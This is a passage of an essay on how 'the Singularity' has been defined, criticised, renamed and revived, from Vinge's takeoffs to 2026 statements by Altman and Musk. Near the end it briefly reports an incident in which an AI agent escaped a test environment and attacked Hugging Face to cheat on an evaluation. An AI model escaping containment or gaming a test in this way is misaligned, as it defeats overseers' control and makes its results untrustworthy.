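Finally, the definitions differ on how abrupt the change has to be. In 2005 Vinge distinguished two kinds of takeoff, the transition to superhuman intelligence. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue even about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff happens very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and has no obvious precursors. Vinge listed Kurzweil's and Moravec's books under soft takeoff, but he saw reasons to think a hard takeoff was plausible and even likely.

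He thought a hard takeoff would be more like a natural disaster than a social change. He imagined one happening as a side effect of an innocent experiment, a marketing coup that went further than anyone intended, or the chaotic climax of an arms race. Since he called both kinds of takeoff the Singularity, abruptness is not part of his definition. It mainly affects whether people have any say in the outcome.

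Hanson's jump is soft by this standard. He estimates that if the next transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy will be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. The copied workers don't produce a hard takeoff either, because with a doubling time of six months, world output grows only about 1.6% in 100 hours. But the intelligence explosion school's strong claim fits a hard takeoff much better than a soft one.

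Some time limit does seem necessary, as an exchange between Hanson and Chalmers shows. Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because intelligence is already rising. IQ scores go up by about three points a decade, which psychologists call the Flynn effect, and culture develops as well, so people would eventually reach any level of intelligence. Chalmers answered that three points a decade makes only 90 points in 300 years, which would be impressive but far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human. Chalmers is right that timing matters. His claim about superintelligence is also a claim about speed, because without a deadline ordinary history might be enough to make it true.

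A soft takeoff should produce evidence as it happens, such as shorter intervals between equal improvements. A hard takeoff gives no obvious warning, so a decade without such signs counts against a soft takeoff but hardly at all against a hard one. People can still judge how plausible a hard takeoff is by asking what further improvement would require. If every large gain needs new chip factories or experiments that take months, little can happen in 100 hours. A hard takeoff is far more believable if a program could make large gains by rewriting itself on the computers it already has.

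### Eden's case for a single idea

Eden makes the best case that writers on the singularity are discussing the same thing. He argued in 2016 that careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. These three features usefully leave out infinity, which hardly anyone believes in, and allow for both soft and hard takeoffs, since Eden's discontinuity can last hours or decades. They would also explain why people with such different expectations have kept attending the same conferences.

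The accounts don't agree on what accelerates, so the fact that they all include acceleration doesn't mean they describe the same change. Eden's own examples are intelligence in Good's account, computation per dollar in Kurzweil's and economic growth in Hanson's. In the case of the copied workers, output accelerates but intelligence doesn't. In the case of the quiet genius, there may be no acceleration at all, because steady progress can carry a machine past the human level.

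Eden's split between artificial minds and enhanced human ones weakens his case less than it might seem to, because one definition can cover two causes. Vinge's did, just as "flood" covers both a burst dam and a high tide. But discontinuity becomes harder to define, because in the human version it depends on the observer. Eden compares it to an event horizon beyond which people can't see, and people who enhance themselves would cross that horizon. They might follow every step of the change and notice no break, while their unenhanced neighbours saw one.

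Eden presents the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson as a critic who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, compares complex systems by how much energy flows through each gram per second. In his units, the rate is about 2 for the Sun, 20,000 for a human body, 150,000 for a human brain and 500,000 for modern society. He finds that the highest values have risen faster and faster over 14 billion years, through stars, plants, animals and machines.

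But Chaisson doesn't quite reject discontinuity. He writes that a technological singularity, if that means an evolutionary milestone, "is indeed near". He denies only that his data show one "of singular import or uniqueness", because the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the birth of language were milestones too. He also remarks that the word, oddly, implies a plural. Like Hanson, he describes many discontinuities, whereas Eden expects one. Both Chaisson and Hanson reject uniqueness, which isn't among Eden's three features, although many people would assume it from the phrase "the Singularity".

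Chaisson's support for superintelligence is also weaker than Eden suggests. He warns that his measure is of complexity and not necessarily of intelligence, and his results support that warning. His own laptop scored nearly twice as high as a human brain, and the newest fighter jets scored more than 500 times as high.

Hanson's emulated workers are not superintelligent. Eden could still apply the third feature to his scenario by treating the whole economy as the superintelligent mind, but by that standard cities, universities and large companies were superintelligent long ago, and the feature no longer identifies anything new. A world with billions of tireless experts would certainly solve problems that no individual could. Hanson also seems to think of intelligence collectively, since he counted cultural and economic development as growth in intelligence in his reply to Chalmers.

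Eden mentions a simpler solution in a footnote. The definition he and his colleagues published in 2013 left out superintelligence because they thought it was implied. Taken literally, that shorter definition covers Hanson's scenario, in which the economy accelerates and breaks with the past. It also covers the Industrial Revolution, which Hanson would happily call a singularity but most people who use the word would not.

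The closest thing the definitions have to a common subject is probably a significant increase in the world's "mental capital", meaning people or machines able to do skilled work. Sandberg remarks that this happens in most senses of the term. It fits Hanson's workers and Kurzweil's billionfold increase, and it fits a superhuman mind if quality counts as well as quantity. But mental capital has also increased enormously since 1800, as the world's population rose from about one billion to more than eight billion and most people learned to read. A definition that separates the Singularity from the last two centuries has to specify how much more mental capital it takes, how clever the minds must be or how quickly they must arrive, and the four views disagree on those points.

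## Whether to keep the word, and what has been used instead

If two people can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the Singularity has happened, one remedy is to stop using the word. Some people who proposed this doubted that machines would suddenly overtake human intelligence, but others expected it. They objected to the word for different reasons, some much stronger than others.

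### Whether the metaphor is wrong

*Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (2014) is a debate about the metaphor between the journalist George Dvorsky and the novelist Ramez Naam. Naam thought smarter-than-human machines were possible but much further off than enthusiasts believed. He objected to the word because a singularity in mathematics is "a divide-by-zero moment", when a value goes from a finite number to infinity. He said a machine twice as smart as a person could not suddenly make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky answered that nobody claimed it could, only that machine intelligence might rise very high in a fairly short time. Naam replied that in that case people should stop using the word.

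Naam's definition is too narrow. A corner in a curve is also a singularity, and Vinge had noted in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that nothing has to become infinite. A name also doesn't have to be literally accurate. The Big Bang was not an explosion in the ordinary sense, but cosmologists kept the name, which causes little trouble because they agree on what it refers to.

An inaccurate name does more harm when people's arguments repeat the inaccuracy. In *Against The Singularity*, the essayist Tim Tyler quotes an advocate's version of the speed explosion, in which machines take over computer research and double their speed at ever shorter intervals until "Singularity". Tyler answers that researchers need experiments as well as thought, that robots do not become twice as capable every two years, and that physical limits would stop the doublings before the speed became infinite.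 These are good objections to the argument rather than to the word, since the argument would be just as weak under another name.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo called the whole idea incoherent because growth levels off. The amount of information anyone can process depends on how many particles they can reach. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth must eventually end. This rules out infinite progress, but it doesn't make the other versions incoherent. A bomb's energy output also levels off when the fuel runs out, and "explosion" is still the right word for it. The important question is how far growth can go before it levels off, and the physical limit that Sandberg cites is extremely high.

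Szabo also remarked that if a singularity is just something people can't predict, the stock market is a permanent one. Tyler similarly argues that if your model of the future breaks down, the problem is with the model, and nothing special has to happen in the future itself. There is also no single date when prediction ends, because different things become unpredictable on different timescales. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while detailed weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks.

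Tyler then argues that the limit will keep receding as data, models and computers improve. This is less convincing, because weather forecasts improved while the weather stayed much the same, whereas the actions of minds greater than our own would be much harder to forecast than what we forecast before.

### Whether it has too many meanings

The word's ambiguity is a worse fault than its inaccuracy. Tyler complains that people have redefined it so freely that critics face "something of a moving target". If a critic shows that exponential curves have no special point, one defender may reply that the claim was about prediction. If she then questions the claim about prediction, another may reply that it was about machine intelligence.

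Tyler's own essay suggests that this ambiguity is manageable. It slowed him down, but he still answered each meaning in turn. He responds to the claim that the coming events are "singular" because they are unique by pointing out that the Second World War and the moon landings were unique too, and nobody calls them singularities. He accepts one of the meanings, the intelligence explosion, as a reasonable idea, but says that it "already has a perfectly good name" and has already begun.

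In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is Nonsense*, he quotes Bostrom's observation that even a single author may use the word differently on different occasions. Bostrom distinguished three meanings, which he called verticality (extremely fast technological development), superintelligence (the creation of superhuman AI) and unpredictability (a point beyond which people can predict almost nothing).

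Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist (someone who hopes to improve human beings with technology), complained about the word as a supporter of the idea, whereas Tyler was a critic who couldn't tell which claim to attack. When people were discussing Kurzweil's plans for Singularity University, Anissimov argued that three competing schools had left the word without a useful meaning, according to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*. He was interested in superintelligence as "a discrete technological milestone", which he thought would have an enormous effect whether technology in general was speeding up or slowing down. Because people also used the word for claims about exponential growth, he had to answer for those claims even though his own view didn't depend on them.

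Anissimov also proposed settling the meaning by sticking to the "original documents", according to Singularity Weblog. But Ulam's article doesn't mention thinking machines, Good's doesn't use the word, and Vinge's paper gives unpredictability as the reason for the name. The rule would work if everyone agreed to treat Vinge's 1993 paper as the original, though Kurzweil and Hanson would then need another word for what they describe.

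### The search for a better metaphor

Tyler suggests "revolution". Historians already speak of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so a future historian could naturally write about an "intelligence revolution". He objects that Hanson did the reverse by calling the Industrial Revolution a singularity, which he describes as "pandering to pseudoscience". Tyler's term is less misleading, since nobody expects a revolution to involve infinity, but it isn't more precise. An "intelligence revolution" could mean that machines surpass people in every field or that every office worker gets a good assistant.

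In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, the internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton (2004) asked his readers for suggestions. He thought Vinge's concept was important and needed a name, but that "Singularity" was wrong for people who knew the mathematics and meaningless to everyone else. He compared the change to the arrival of language. Human ancestors who couldn't speak could never have understood poetry, however long it was explained to them, yet nobody could point to the second when language began. He wanted a metaphor like a blind corner, which you can't see around until you get there.

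His readers offered several:

- "Technological phase change", because water follows different rules from ice, and some of the ice can remain while the rest melts.
- "Tipping point", which epidemiologists use for the moment when a small event turns a contained infection into an epidemic.
- "The Spike", from Broderick, who had already used it as the title of his book.
- "The Emergence", which suggests something new arising without saying how.

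Each of the more informative alternatives implies a theory of what will happen. "Phase change" implies new rules but not necessarily new minds, "tipping point" implies a small cause, and "spike" emphasizes speed. People who disagree about the Singularity would therefore disagree about which replacement to choose, for the same reasons.

One reader, Brian Atkins, defended the word "Singularity". He wrote that after a hard takeoff, people might look back and identify the 75.8 hours in 2018 when everything changed. A change that fast would look like a corner on a graph of human history, so the mathematical term would fit quite well. But Vinge also applied the word to soft takeoffs, and this defence doesn't work for those.

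### Reasons to keep it

The best reason to keep "the Singularity" is that it names a set of related questions: whether machines will surpass people, whether they would then improve themselves, whether the economy would grow faster, and how much of this anyone could foresee. An answer to one often affects the others, and no other familiar word covers them all. Chalmers, who uses the word for Good's intelligence explosion, admits that the process might not be a singularity in the strict sense but finds the name "not altogether inappropriate".

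A loose word can also help a new field to get started. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909 without claiming to know what genes were made of, and biologists used the word productively for decades before anyone found out. "The Singularity" may have helped similarly, since Chalmers's article under that title drew 26 commentaries from people with very different interests. But geneticists could use breeding experiments to check whether they were talking about the same gene, while writers on the Singularity have had no common test. Eden found that the looseness of the word hindered the debate he was trying to organise.

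Another option is to keep the word and state which sense you mean. LessWrong, a website for discussion of reasoning and AI, does this in its entry on the term, which describes several meanings and says that the site mostly focuses on the intelligence explosion. The *FAI FAQ draft*, which its writer posted for comment, also lists three senses. But readers found that it attributed the quoted phrase "event horizon" to Vinge's 1993 paper, which doesn't mention one. One reader asked whether Vinge had made the comparison with a black hole somewhere else, and he had made it in his 1983 magazine column.

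A stated definition works well in a long text by one author, but less well in a headline or a short post, where there is no room for it. And a writer who has written "the Singularity, in the sense of an intelligence explosion" could just write "intelligence explosion".

### How researchers moved away from it

Several people who worked on the subject eventually dropped the word, mostly because of what it suggested to others. Naam complained that people offered the Singularity as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty. Tyler thought the word was mainly marketing, because people who used it usually wanted their audience to contribute or invest, whether they promised a wonderful future or a terrible one. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but the claims may still be true, just as a charity that asks for money may be right about the floods it warns of.

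Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, responded to the problem by explaining what they were not claiming. Both worked at the Singularity Institute. People associated "singularity" with several claims that they did not want to defend, so they said early on that their argument didn't assume that Moore's law would continue or that technological trends were exponential. They then examined three separate claims:

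1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit them enormously.

A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, or accept both and think the danger is small. Either position is much harder to express when the only question is whether "the Singularity is near."

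Yudkowsky is blunter on his personal website, where he writes that the word had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He says the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, "so forget the word". He then explains the issue in terms of minds that exceed the human upper limit on intelligence.

The Institute gave up the word partly for commercial reasons. When Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, it also acquired the Institute's brand and web domain. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, said in the announcement that the meaning of the word "has broadened" since 2000. The Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it would change its name to reduce confusion between the two organisations. Most of the money from the sale would go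 into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" of researchers trying to make advanced AI safe and beneficial.

MIRI (2013) gave more reasons when it announced its new name. Researchers had told it during market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also advised a very general name, since an organisation's activities can change. MIRI's mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. The renaming is weaker evidence against the word than it might seem, because the Institute never said that the concept was confused. It sold a brand that another organisation was using for something else, and chose a more academic-sounding name.

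*The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post about the sale, says that the two organisations had almost nothing in common except the word. Graduates of the university had started saying "I was at Singularity last week", the way people talk about Harvard. The post concludes that it is "time to stop using the word". But in a comment, the author accepted that the term could now mean accelerating technological change in general, and that the university was therefore doing Singularity work.

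The post also praises "machine intelligence" for avoiding a second embarrassing term, "artificial intelligence". After funding for AI collapsed around 1990, many software companies wouldn't use that phrase, even when they employed people trained in the field. A few years after the Institute dropped both terms, companies were putting "AI" in the names of their products. A term's bad reputation can evidently fade if the technology begins to work, so connotation alone is a poor reason to abandon a term permanently.

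*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the clearest reasons for choosing other words. Bostrom says people have used "singularity" confusedly in many senses, and it has picked up an "almost millenarian" air of technological utopia. Since most of these meanings are irrelevant to his argument, he prefers "more precise terminology" and writes about an intelligence explosion, particularly the prospect of machine superintelligence.

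This also lets him separate the evidence for different claims. He describes Hanson's growth modes on the book's second page, but says he doesn't place much weight on them because there are stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously. He does connect the two, saying it is hard to imagine the economy doubling in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. Hanson could agree, since his emulated workers would be faster and cheaper than people but no wiser.

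### Whether the replacements are more precise

Four terms now do most of the work that "the Singularity" used to do. All of them have unclear boundaries.

The dispute over the term "intelligence explosion" is about when Good's loop of self-improvement begins. Tyler thinks it began long ago, because computers already write most machine code and do much of the work of chip design. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the related term "recursive self-improvement" for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does most of it. This broad usage avoids an arbitrary starting point, but it allows recursive self-improvement to be under way for years without anything that looks like an explosion.

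Superintelligence means far surpassing people in "almost" every field, and an exchange in 2026 shows how vague "almost" is. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Elon Musk then posted "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that robots couldn't match what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

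LeCun's examples matter only if physical skills count as fields in which a superintelligence must excel. If they do, a machine could surpass every mathematician and still fall well short of superintelligence. Whether or not they count, Musk's single example would prove little, since a chess program also far exceeds the best human minds in one field.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Bostrom describes such machines as "possessing common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan". Szabo denied that general intelligence exists, because people are hopeless at many tasks that machines do easily, and expected specialised machines to beat general ones in the market. Tyler objects that jobs need very different amounts of intelligence, so machines will catch up with people gradually and never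 cross a single human level.

Writers also switch between AGI and superintelligence when defining the Singularity. A book chapter on the futurist website Transpolitica, also titled *What is the Singularity?*, begins by describing the Singularity as the expected creation of AGI. A few lines later, its formal definition requires AIs that are "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". A machine that only matched human intelligence would meet the first description but not the second.

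Transformative AI is the newest of the four terms, and people define it by its effects. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the funder that later became Coefficient Giving, defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra proposed a more measurable version: AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her definition includes AI that is never used, so a system this capable would meet it even if a government banned the system on the day it was finished, though it would not meet Karnofsky's.

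The copied workers and the quiet genius from the last section show whether the four terms are any improvement.

| Term | Does it apply to the copied workers? | Does it apply to the quiet genius? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | No | No |
| Superintelligence | No | Yes |
| Artificial general intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Transformative AI, by Karnofsky's definition | Yes | No |

Each term has a different pair of answers, and people have used "the Singularity" in senses that match all four pairs. Chalmers's core sense matches the first row, the Singularity Institute's definition matches the second, the description of the Singularity as the creation of AGI matches the third, and Hanson's definition matches the fourth.

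The replacement terms are better, although LeCun and Musk can still disagree about one of them. "Superintelligence" is vague, like "tall", because people agree roughly what it measures but not where to draw the line. "The Singularity" has several distinct meanings, as "bank" does, so two people can use it without noticing that they mean different things. More evidence about a machine's abilities can often settle whether it is superintelligent, but it can't settle whether the Singularity has arrived until people say which meaning they intend.

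### The word in 2025 and 2026

The word "singularity" came back when the heads of AI companies began using it to describe the present. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he was near the singularity but it was unclear on which side. *נקודת האל-חזור* ("The Point of No Return", 2026), from the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, contrasts his caution with Elon Musk's certainty a year later.

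Five months after that post, Altman had decided which side of the singularity we were on. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He says that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this is much less strange than it seems it should be.

Journalists read these lines differently. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point when AI begins to improve itself, which is Good's loop. McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, emphasised how gentle the change was, with most people's daily lives hardly altered. McKay's reading is closer to the view of Kurzweil, who also expects the change to come in small steps.

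Altman's image of a horizon that people cross without noticing fits the physics well. Unlike Vinge with his black hole, though, Altman treats the horizon more as a point of no return and readily describes what lies beyond it. By the Institute's definition, his essay places the Singularity in the future, because he says that people are only close to building superintelligence.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He expected the results to be "hugely positive", another forecast that Vinge's strong claim would rule out. Altman leads a company that sells AI, so Tyler would probably ask what the word was helping to sell.

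Musk used the word in several senses that year. In January, David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, said that AI tools had let him finish more programming projects in one holiday than in the previous ten years, and Musk responded by declaring 2026 the year of the Singularity. Like Kurzweil's, this is a claim about pace, but one programmer's holiday is weak evidence for a change in human life. Kikar HaShabbat mentions studies in which developers with such tools worked 26% to 55% faster. Even a 55% increase is less than a doubling, and it applies only to programming.

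By July Musk was writing "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. These included an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In his later post about the Riemann hypothesis, he instead linked the Singularity to the arrival of superintelligence, as the Institute had done. He could hold all of these views consistently, but each would need different evidence.

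Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the July incident did not show that the Singularity had arrived. He accepted that escaping the test environment would be part of it. But he said the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, whereas these models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

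Jackson's test differs from the four older meanings by making loss of control part of the definition. Vinge and Yudkowsky both worried about losing control of superhuman machines, but neither defined the Singularity that way. A superintelligence that did exactly as its makers asked would meet the Institute's definition but fail Jackson's test. A fairly stupid program that copied itself across the internet and pursued its own aims might come closer to passing.

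The same article says that Kurzweil's version involves an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress. That is much closer to Vinge's version than to Kurzweil's own. Nearly twenty years after Yudkowsky complained about "Singularity paste", a news reader could still easily mistake one writer's claim for another's.

The official language of 2026 avoids some of this. In September, the Associated Press reported, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement to police their own development of AI. Its title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, refers to a kind of machine rather than a break in history. That is sensible for an agreement about what companies should do, because an inspector can examine a machine but not a turning point in history. But the difficulty LeCun raised remains, because any rule that applied only to superintelligent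 systems would have to specify which abilities count and how far beyond people a system must be.
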